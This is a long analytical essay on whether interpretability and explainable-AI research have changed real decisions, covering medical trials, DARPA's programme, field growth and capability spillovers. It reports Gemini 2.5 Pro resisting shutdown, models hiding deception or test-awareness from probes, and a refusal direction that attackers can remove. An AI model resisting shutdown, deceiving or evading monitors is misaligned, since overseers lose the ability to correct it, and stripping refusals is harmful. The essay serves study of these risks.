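The result still counts against the regulators' assumption, because the researchers had made the fault easy to see. The heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model. However, the study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

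### What the reviews add

Reviews of many studies look more favourable at first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions from medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a benefit, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm.

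Some of that benefit comes from the prediction and not the explanation. One of the review's positive examples is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Nearly all the gain came with the prediction alone, and the further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because they had few participants. In the only study that put a system into live use, 45 emergency doctors received accurate predictions with heatmaps and didn't change their diagnoses.

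*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers a wider range of medical AI and is less encouraging. Of its 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm.

Individual experiments suggest why the results vary. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for a series of patients. An AI's suggestion shifted their prescriptions significantly, but adding a simple list of the most important inputs had no further influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations affected them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's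 estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and explanations again added no significant gain overall. However, some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse, and in this study their opinions of how helpful the explanations were matched these effects.

Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. If the advice is always right, anything that persuades people to follow it will look helpful.

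Only 6 of Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies directly tested what happens when the AI is wrong, which is the more useful test. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, and both used explanations designed to slow clinicians down or present opposing arguments. Two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI had misclassified them.

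### Maps that ignore the model

Some explanations aren't worth acting on because they barely depend on the model. AI Frontiers gives the example of Guided Backpropagation, a method whose saliency maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network. Randomising the network erases what it learned, so the maps should change.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in 2018 and found that some methods passed, including Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's last image-processing layer. Medical researchers use Grad-CAM more often than Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test. Ud Din and colleagues found Grad-CAM in 20 of the studies they reviewed and Guided Backpropagation in only 2.

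A map that passes the test can still be of little use to a doctor. It may show that the model relied on the lower left lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid, a scar or a medical tube. In one study, radiologists found the maps for prostate scans hard to interpret and rated all the methods poorly. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that a radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features rather than which pixels mattered.

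### What DARPA's programme concluded

The goal of DARPA's Explainable AI programme was for people to trust AI systems appropriately, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. This should include trusting a system less when it is wrong. By July 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's manager.

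Turek's main conclusions are modest. People prefer AI systems that explain their decisions. Explanations improve performance only on tasks hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. They help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases.

The last conclusion is hard to reconcile with Jabbour and colleagues' trial, where explanations gave clinicians no clear benefit with the biased models, when they needed help most. The two bodies of research used different tasks and explanations, which may account for the difference. A user who can check an explanation against something they know is better placed than one who has to work out why a heatmap is over the spine. In medicine, Jabbour and colleagues' result is the better guide because they tested clinicians on real X-rays.

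The programme had clearer successes with developers. One technique corrected some of a classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence it used on a new image with the evidence it had used in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Another tool helped people find backdoors in deliberately poisoned classifiers, and as of September 2020, people using it did better than the automated systems alone. These were research results, and Turek's slides include no example of a military system that anyone changed or rejected because of an explanation.

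### How far the record carries over to frontier models

| Industry | Reason to explain | Common method | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lending | Legal duty to give the main reasons for a refusal | Scorecard points or SHAP | No published case of a changed model |
| Automated credit assessment in the EU | Legal right to an intelligible explanation | Account of the procedure, or of how other data would change the result | Court ruling for one customer; no known change to a model |
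| US insurance | Legal duty to disclose when a credit report raised the price | Notice naming the agency | No published case |
| Medicine | Clinical safety and regulators' guidance | Heatmaps and readable models | Pneumonia network kept out of use in the 1990s; weak effects on doctors' decisions |
| Defence research | Aim of the DARPA programme | Heatmaps, examples and others | Better classifiers in the laboratory |

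This record doesn't provide a percentage that applies to AI companies. Nobody counts the models that lenders or hospitals repair or abandon before launch, and the famous cases are unlikely to be typical. The medical trials do provide rates, but they measure whether a person made a better decision about one patient, not whether anyone changed the model.

The trials also differ from most work at AI developers. A doctor with a few minutes and a heatmap can only accept or reject a prediction, whereas Anthropic's interpretability researchers can study a model for weeks, run experiments on it and ask colleagues to retrain it. They are more like the engineers in Bhatt and colleagues' study, who used explanations for debugging. The trials better indicate what would happen if developers gave feature labels or verbalizer descriptions to busy reviewers who couldn't check them. Those reviewers might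 well miss a fault even when the explanation showed it, as many clinicians did.

Requiring lenders to explain their decisions has produced notices for applicants, but there is little sign that it has produced better models. A law requiring AI companies to publish explanations of their models' behaviour could also fail to improve the models unless it required the companies to fix the problems they found.

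The pneumonia case is the hardest to repeat. The researchers had 46 inputs with names that doctors understood, and logistic regression was good enough to use instead of neural networks. Rejecting the networks lowered AUC by about 0.02 on one dataset and 0.09 on the other. A company with an opaque language model has no readable alternative of similar ability, so the same caution would mean not releasing the product. OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's, and released it.

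## Has interpretability brought people and prestige to AI safety?

Interpretability has probably brought people into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, but surveys of new researchers don't show how many. The number of interpretability researchers has grown from a handful to hundreds, and some have moved on to other safety problems. There is less evidence that the field's prestige has given its researchers more say inside AI companies.

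Some argue that interpretability draws talented people because it is attractive as science, cheap to start and respected in universities, and that these people learn about safety and may later work on other parts of it. If so, interpretability could have done a lot of good without directly changing many decisions. The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
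|---|---|
| Interpretability appeals to newcomers | Partly measured, in one large training programme |
| The field has grown to hundreds of people | Estimated, with a good deal of guesswork |
| Recruits would not otherwise have worked on safety | Asserted; one survey bears on it indirectly |
| Recruits go on to other useful safety work | Individual cases; surveys don't separate recruits by subject |
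| Prestige gives interpretability teams influence inside developers | Asserted |

### Why newcomers choose it

One of Nanda's early projects shows the appeal. He trained a small network on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. By studying the network's parameters, he found that it had learned a method based on trigonometry. It treats the numbers *a* and *b* as angles, ω*a* and ω*b*, where ω is a multiple of 2π/*p*, and combines them with the identity

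cos(ω*a* + ω*b*) = cos ω*a* · cos ω*b* − sin ω*a* · sin ω*b*

Angles that differ by a full turn are the same, so the method drops multiples of *p* automatically. Nobody had programmed this method. Nanda found the result beautiful, and it encouraged him to think that researchers might understand everything important in much larger networks.

A beginner can do this kind of work on a free online notebook. In a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said newcomers need few concepts before they can follow current papers. He recommends replicating a paper and then extending it. He thinks interpretability has better teaching materials than newer subjects such as AI control. With weekly mentoring, people new to the field have often produced papers for leading conferences within three or four months.

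MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about ten weeks. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability and 37% of talks were on mechanistic interpretability. The organisers had to give the subject the whole first day of a two-day symposium. These shares partly reflect which mentors MATS chose, not just what newcomers wanted, but the organisers reported strong interest from people applying to be scholars and mentors alike.

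### How large the field is

Nanda put the field at a couple of hundred people in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. It lists ten organisations under interpretability, with an estimated 122 staff in total, or about a fifth of the 600. Six of the ten started in 2024.

These figures are rough. The writer looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. All 40 safety staff attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company has other safety teams. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't count, because the post puts those companies in other categories. Without Anthropic, the total for interpretability falls to 82.

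The estimates of growth are even weaker. The post uses each organisation's current staff number for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who was around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked in it then, compared with the post's estimate of about 50, and the writer agreed that the estimate was too high.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the practical style of research that Nanda's team now favours. Its list of people associated with this work includes Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category is loosely defined. Together, the estimates support "hundreds of people" but not a more precise figure.

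### Would they have worked on safety anyway?

Interpretability can grow by attracting outsiders or people who were already going to work on AI safety, but only outsiders add to the total number of safety researchers.

MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have done that winter without the programme. About 24% would have done alignment research alone and 13% would have done it with a mentor, so more than a third were already committed to the subject. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes, which suggests that MATS brought in some outsiders. But the survey did not ask about interpretability, and many of the scholars might have joined just as readily to study something else.

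By Nanda's own account, interpretability itself drew him in. He had heard that neural networks were inscrutable and found this depressing, then came across work by Chris Olah, who showed that researchers could find meaningful units inside image models. Nanda later worked for Olah at Anthropic before leading the team at Google DeepMind. He has since supervised many of the field's newcomers, about 60 by the count in MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which is equal to roughly 13% of the 446 alumni MATS had in January 2026.

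University researchers are harder to count as recruits to safety. Nanda says that many academics who study interpretability talk to safety researchers less than he would like. A professor who studies how a language model stores grammar may have no interest in catastrophic risk, and would have studied the same thing even if the safety community didn't exist.

### Where the recruits went

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because some of the people counted were outside the survey's scope. It also disclosed that two more alumni working on capabilities had replied too late to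 be included in the statistics.

People who left safety may have been less likely to reply. If one in ten of the 85 or so people who didn't reply had gone into capabilities work, the true share would still be only about 6%. The survey doesn't split the results by subject, though MATS noted that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who were continuing with research.

A later survey, of MATS alumni in 2025, is less useful. According to an analysis of the 123 replies, 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort work for an AI safety organisation, but the analysis's own table gives 83% to 100%. The table also puts between half and all of each cohort at frontier AI companies, without separating safety teams from other staff. Successful alumni were also more likely to reply, according to the analysis.

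Some people have moved from interpretability to other safety work. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda mentored, now works on AI control at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Marius Hobbhahn published mechanistic interpretability research while at MATS and went on to run Apollo Research. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". That is a claim about the effect of MATS rather than of interpretability, since Hobbhahn might have started Apollo after working on any other safety topic.

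Others have gone into companies or new organisations. MATS reports that a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Goodfire and Guide Labs account for 33 of the 122 staff in the 2025 estimate. Nanda praised Goodfire's researchers but said he was "baffled" that startups without a product could raise $50 million. Researchers at such companies can still help safety, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI may do so. But the companies also need customers, whose needs may have little to do with dangerous AI, as with the Rakuten filter.

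### Prestige outside the field

In January, MIT Technology Review (2026) named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies of the year. The magazine chooses technologies it expects to have a large impact, in fields that include medicine and climate as well as AI. The choice is good evidence of the subject's standing but poor evidence that the research works, because the list appeared about a month after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. Astral Codex Ten, which also has a large readership, has published a much less hopeful account of the research than the magazine's.

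Universities also take the subject seriously. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Its contributors include researchers at Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv University, King's College London and Imperial College London, as well as people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Apollo and METR. Interpretability has therefore given academics and safety organisations a shared research agenda, even if Nanda is right that the two groups don't talk enough.

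Safety research outside interpretability has also won academic awards. In its account of its summer 2024 cohort, MATS mentions contributions to a paper that won a best paper award at ICML, a major machine learning conference. The paper was about debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems by having them argue against each other.

### Influence inside AI companies

Interpretability researchers take part in some important processes at AI companies. At Anthropic, they helped run the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, and their findings appear regularly in the company's system cards. At Google DeepMind, they contributed to the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Prestige may have helped them gain these roles, but so may having tools the companies wanted to use.

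Nanda's account of how his team earns influence centres on trust rather than awards. He told Wiblin that he wants decision makers at Google DeepMind to trust the safety team when it reports that something is dangerous. To keep that trust, the team also has to tell them when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless. It did this after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown out of confusion. Nanda had suspected that the behaviour might be a real problem, but his manager had always thought it was boring, and the investigation proved the manager right. That result may have made Nanda's next warning more credible, but he describes no decision that has depended on this trust.

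OpenAI's Superalignment team is a warning against relying on reputation, since the company dissolved it within a year despite its prominent leaders.

### Did it take people from more useful work?

Critics argue that interpretability's popularity draws people away from more useful work. Nanda partly agrees. He calls the subject "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find too appealing to resist, even if it isn't the best use of their time, and thinks it attracts too large a share of new safety researchers. He worries that too few people seem excited about supervising systems more capable than themselves, or about methods of detecting misalignment that would still work if developers trained models against them.

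The staff estimates seem to support him. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 11 people at organisations devoted to AI control and 122 at organisations listed under interpretability. The real gap is smaller, because control researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear under other headings.

Interpretability most clearly crowds out other subjects where training places are limited. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and had too little money to admit as many as its mentors wanted, so each place given to an interpretability scholar was unavailable to a scholar in another subject. Mentors' time was also limited, and 95% of them said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. With about 60 scholars a cohort in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, MATS was large enough to worry about steering the whole field by accident.

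MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to support more work on evaluations, control and the supervision of advanced AI. MATS says that for its winter 2025 cohort it reduced interpretability's share and brought in an advisory board to help choose mentors. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that by January 2026 interpretability made up about 26% of the programme and evaluations 27%.

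The number of people studying interpretability at MATS may have barely changed, though. If each scholar gave one presentation, 52% of the 63 scholars in 2023–24 would be about 33 people. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, and 26% would be about 31. The percentages measure slightly different things, but this rough comparison suggests that MATS made room for other subjects mostly by growing.

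Kidd also said that most of the money and people in AI safety now go towards building AI systems that can speed up alignment research. If he is right, interpretability never came close to crowding out the rest of AI safety. It probably appealed most to people entering the field.

One reply to the critics is that people aren't interchangeable. Nanda thinks he would be much less effective in another field, because he is motivated by quick experiments and understanding how things work. He also points out that a field can grow only as fast as its senior researchers can train people, so sending every interpretability student to AI control would leave many without a mentor. Even so, he advises newcomers with no strong preference to choose a less crowded field.

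The other reply is that the skills transfer. Google DeepMind's team lists several that it thinks interpretability researchers bring to other safety problems:

- working directly with a model's activations
- investigating one odd behaviour in depth
- designing experiments that could prove a favourite explanation wrong
- using tools that suggest explanations nobody had thought of

Its best example is Anthropic's steering study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team doesn't count this as mechanistic interpretability, since the main result was an application rather than an explanation. But the team thinks interpretability researchers were the right people to do the study because they were used to working with activations.

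That argument is fair for the first skill on the list but weaker for experimental design, since the team admits that a scientific mindset is not unique to interpretability. Someone who had spent two years testing models for deception would also know how to design a careful experiment, and would know more about deception. Nanda says that people outside the big companies could have done work like the shutdown investigation on an open model.

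The team's change of direction is the strongest evidence on both sides. Its researchers moved to more practical safety problems and did useful work there, so their training carried over. But they moved partly because they were disappointed with SAEs, which didn't seem to them useful enough to justify the field's investment.

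## What would have happened without interpretability research?

Developers would probably have trained, released and guarded most of their models in much the same way. Transcript readers, text classifiers and unusual prompts could have done most of what developers used white-box tools for, though sometimes at a higher cost. The main loss would have been Anthropic's steered safety tests, which have no good substitute. Even the method behind those tests could have come from academic research, without the large effort to reverse-engineer networks.

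### Three worlds to compare

The answer depends on how much research goes missing. Three imagined worlds cover most of what people mean by the question:

- The no-internals world: nobody studies what happens between a model's input and its output. Developers give models tasks and read what they write.
- The academic-only world: researchers still train probes, compute SHAP scores and steer models, but nobody starts the mechanistic programme, and AI companies don't set up teams for it. Representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and edits them, still exists here because it doesn't depend on taking networks apart piece by piece.
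- The small-programme world: the mechanistic programme exists with a quarter of its staff, or about 30 people instead of the roughly 120 in the 2025 estimate.

SAEs might also have been developed if academics alone had done interpretability research. Amodei writes that Anthropic borrowed the technique from signal processing and discovered its use on neural networks "in parallel with others". But without company teams, few people would have had the computing power or the access to train SAEs on commercial models.

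### What developers would have used instead

Each cell below gives the likely substitute, the delay and the loss of quality. Cells marked M have a published measurement relevant to the loss of quality. Cells marked J are entirely judgement, as are the delays in every cell.

| Use | No internals | Academic only | Small programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature monitor during training | Language models that read transcripts; no delay; misses some reasoning the model never writes down (J) | Probes for a fixed list of concepts; up to a year later; fewer unexpected findings (J) | The same SAE features; a few months later; little worse (J) |
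| Steering against awareness of being tested | More realistic tests and replays of real work; no delay; unspoken awareness stays hidden (J) | Steering with pairs of sentences; a year or more later; about as good (M) | The same method; a few months later at most; about as good (M) |
| Probes in live products | Text classifiers; no delay; about eight times the computation (M) | The same probes; a few months later; about as good (J) | The same probes; no delay; no worse (J) |
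| Audits for planted faults | Prefilling and plain-text completion; no delay; better in the largest comparison, worse on some planted secrets (M) | The same, plus probes; activation oracles perhaps a year later (J) | Much the same; activation oracles a few months later (J) |

Anthropic already had the main substitute for its feature monitor, a transcript reader that it ran on the same training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also lists evaluation of the training environments and monitoring of the training data as separate checks. If only academics had done interpretability research, the company could have come even closer to replacing the monitor. Its researchers found many of the monitor's features by building matched examples for a list of concepts, and they could have used the same examples to train ordinary probes. They would have missed concepts nobody thought to list, but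 the company hasn't published how many of its useful findings came from such concepts.

Steering a model to reduce its awareness of being tested is the use of interpretability that would be hardest to replace. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it can't think of another method it expects to work better. Making tests more realistic gets harder as models improve, because a model may recognise text written by another language model. That rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. Developers can also test a model by replaying real work, as OpenAI did, though the model may still suspect a test.

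Steering needed very little of the field's research. Jack Lindsey's team, which ran the steering study in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, had five people. Google DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but the best method used a single pair of prompts. That is why a world with only a small interpretability programme would have lost so little.

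More would have been lost if interpretability research had happened only in academia, because the work requires people inside the company who have access to the new model and practice working with activations. Anthropic had such people because its founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. OpenAI cited no steered test when it released GPT-6 Astra, a year after Anthropic published its first. If a company with its own interpretability researchers didn't adopt a simple published method within a year, a delay of a year or more seems plausible in a world where no company had such researchers.

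Anthropic reported steered tests for models it released between September 2025 and May 2026. If the research had come a year later, the company would have had to assess all of them without these tests. It released them all anyway, so the delay would have left it less well informed but would not clearly have changed any release decision.

Probes would probably have appeared as long as people trained classifiers on activations, which academics have done since 2016. Even if nobody had studied model internals, engineers who wanted a filter that uses little compute might have retrained a model's last layer to flag dangerous requests.

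For audits, the comparison favours black-box tools, and the best-known white-box success is less impressive than it looks. In the hidden-objective game that Marks and colleagues set, the auditors had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to plant the objective. Google DeepMind's team points out that some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Auditors could have searched the same text without access to the model's internals.

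### What the research cost

The largest loss is the other work that interpretability researchers might have done. In the small-programme world, about 90 people would be doing something else. If all of them had worked on other safety problems, the rest of the field would have been about a fifth larger. If half had left safety altogether, it would have been about a tenth larger. Which figure is closer depends on how many of them would have worked on safety without interpretability, which is disputed.

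Money is a smaller concern because some of it was never available for other safety research. For example, venture capital firms invested about $207 million in Goodfire to earn a return.

The savings from probes could cover the field's wages. Suppose each of the 120 people costs $300,000 a year, an invented figure that puts the total at $36 million. On the rough estimates for Anthropic's safeguards, using a probe instead of a small text classifier as the first check saves about $58,000 for every $1 million spent on answering users. A developer spending about $620 million a year on answering users would therefore save as much as the whole field costs. This would improve safety only if the cheaper filter let the company screen more traffic. Little of the saving is due to the mechanistic programme, since the academic-only world would have had probes too.

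False reassurance could do more harm, but nobody has published a case in which a developer released a dangerous model because a white-box result wrongly cleared it. AI Frontiers gives an example of how this could happen. In a 2021 study, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different dataset, the sentences that most activated the neuron no longer fit that pattern. A company that had labelled the neuron using the first dataset could have monitored it for the wrong thing and taken its inactivity as reassurance.

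The closest real example of false reassurance is Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, although the steered audit probably had little to do with the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz also gave lawmakers false reassurance when it claimed that the industry had solved the black-box problem. That claim would have been harder to make without interpretability research to cite.

Some findings also help attackers. Google DeepMind's team cites its own discovery that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Anyone with the model's parameters can remove that direction and get answers the developer tried to block. The added harm is probably small, because they can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

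### Did it help to build more capable models?

It did, and the influence on Mamba that Orgad and colleagues describe is real. Two earlier designs drew on the same research more directly.

All three designs try to avoid the main expense of transformers, whose work grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model updates its running summary *h* with each new token *x*:

*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ

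In the older designs, *A* and *B* were the same for every token, so the model had no way to remember one word and ignore the next.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state-space models were worse than transformers at language. They used small tests of skills that researchers had proposed as the basis of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. In the induction-head test, the model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. Two existing state-space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

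Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs couldn't recall what had followed an event or compare tokens across the text. They built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100%. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 for one of the older designs and 20.6 for a transformer.

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, credited mechanistic interpretability by name. They used similar tests to work out which properties of a transformer mattered, then built a replacement for its central component. The resulting model matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

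Gu and Dao (2023) say in *Mamba* that they built on intuition from two tests, induction heads and selective copying, that require a model to memorise some tokens and skip others. They made *B* and other parameters depend on the current token so that the model could keep or ignore it. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

Mamba would probably have arrived without the research on induction heads, perhaps somewhat later. The selective-copying test adapts a 2016 test and exposes the same weakness. Researchers had also tried a limited form of selection in 2020, before anyone had described induction heads. According to Gu and Dao, the main obstacle was that selective models were slow to compute, which they solved with a new algorithm unrelated to interpretability. The finding therefore keeps its grade of "used."

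The influence on H3 was stronger, because Fu and colleagues designed the layer to pass the tests. However, one of the two, the recall test, may have had another origin. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits it to the 2022 paper on induction heads, while Fu and colleagues cite a different source. The recall test has since become a popular way to assess new designs and takes little compute, so it may still be helping to advance capabilities.

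Orgad and colleagues count Mamba among interpretability's successes. People who value the field only for safety may consider Mamba harmful, since it helps developers build more capable models sooner. Outsiders can't measure that harm, partly because developers of the most capable models often keep their architectures secret.

### Where critics and defenders disagree

In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott make the broadest case against mechanistic interpretability. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by tracing molecules. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out the rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

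Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability research should get fewer resources, and that anyone planning for AI safety should assume it will fail. They cite a 2023 Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It took months of intensive work to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and those neurons did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

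This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model, but it is weaker against the uses in the table. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents a prompt as a likely test needs only one answer, which may be much simpler than the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept most of those uses, since representation engineering also reads and edits activations. In May 2025, it was reasonable for them to conclude that mechanistic work had produced almost no returns. Anthropic published its first test using steering four months later, with a method close to the kind they recommend.

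Others in the field were already more optimistic that summer. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that the number of success stories was "rising fast", though researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind agrees that complete explanations are out of reach for now but thinks partial ones are enough. It believes networks contain some understandable structure that drives their main behaviours, and a long tail of messy rules that researchers have barely begun to explain. The useful results came from the understandable structure.

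Sceptics who credit simpler methods can question what the mechanistic programme added. Probes, sentence pairs and prefilling matched or beat the more elaborate tools in most published comparisons. On this view, the programme contributed to the safety tests mainly by supplying people who knew how to work with activations.

Amodei expects the important results later. He wrote in April 2025 that researchers could now trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, which nobody could do a year earlier. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean researchers had found about 3% at best.

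He also hoped that interpretability would catch models having deceitful or power-hungry thoughts, because the debate about such risks then rested mostly on theory. By late 2026, the Hugging Face attack and the early versions of Mythos Preview had provided plenty of evidence of dangerous behaviour. Activations helped Anthropic interpret some of that behaviour, but the company found it by other means.

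Much of the disagreement is about whether simple methods will keep working as models get better at hiding things. Leo Gao's example in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a model that only pretends to be honest, is one reason to prepare for them to fail. If prefilling stops getting models to reveal secrets and probes miss deception that is later discovered, the ambitious programme will look much more valuable. Astra's less informative reasoning is a small step toward such failures. But a model that learns to hide its intentions from a probe might hide them from an SAE as well.

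Amodei also disagrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about whether the unexplained part of a network will keep shrinking. Google DeepMind's team reports that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones missed, which supports Amodei's view, but some error remains, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's. Nobody knows how small the error needs to be, so a rising success rate on practical tasks would be better evidence.

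### Is it too early to judge?

Like David Bau, a critic replying to Google DeepMind's post defended curiosity-driven research. The critic's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. Orgad and colleagues also call a negative verdict premature, because the models that the field studies took their current form only in the past five years.

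Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the research has been going on for more than a decade. The methods are that old, but the models they are now used on are newer. A method that failed on image classifiers in 2015 might still work on a language model, but the earlier failure should remain some evidence against it. Otherwise, no amount of failure would ever count, because researchers could start over with each new kind of model.

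The comparison with Newton and Darwin is also selective. People remember them because their curiosity led to important discoveries, and have forgotten most of the researchers whose curiosity didn't. The same defence would work for any subject that interests clever people, so it can't show how large the interpretability field should be. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some of the field should do undirected research, though its members disagree about how much. The team thinks researchers already do more of it than is useful because many of them find it the most appealing kind of work.

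Another problem with the argument from unpredictability is that the benefits may not go to safety. Induction heads are the best example of a curiosity-driven finding that changed what people outside the field built. Anthropic's researchers were among those who described them, and within a year Fu and colleagues had used tests based on them to design a more capable kind of language model. Funding basic interpretability research for its unforeseen benefits also risks unforeseen harms.

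If extremely capable systems arrive as soon as Amodei thought they could, interpretability research that matures in the 2030s will come too late for many of the decisions it was meant to inform. People who expect such systems decades from now can more easily justify waiting for the research to mature.

The case for basic science justifies continuing mechanistic interpretability research, but it doesn't require a field of the present size. Thirty people could probably have kept most of the long-term possibilities open, although a smaller field would have trained fewer people and tested fewer ideas.
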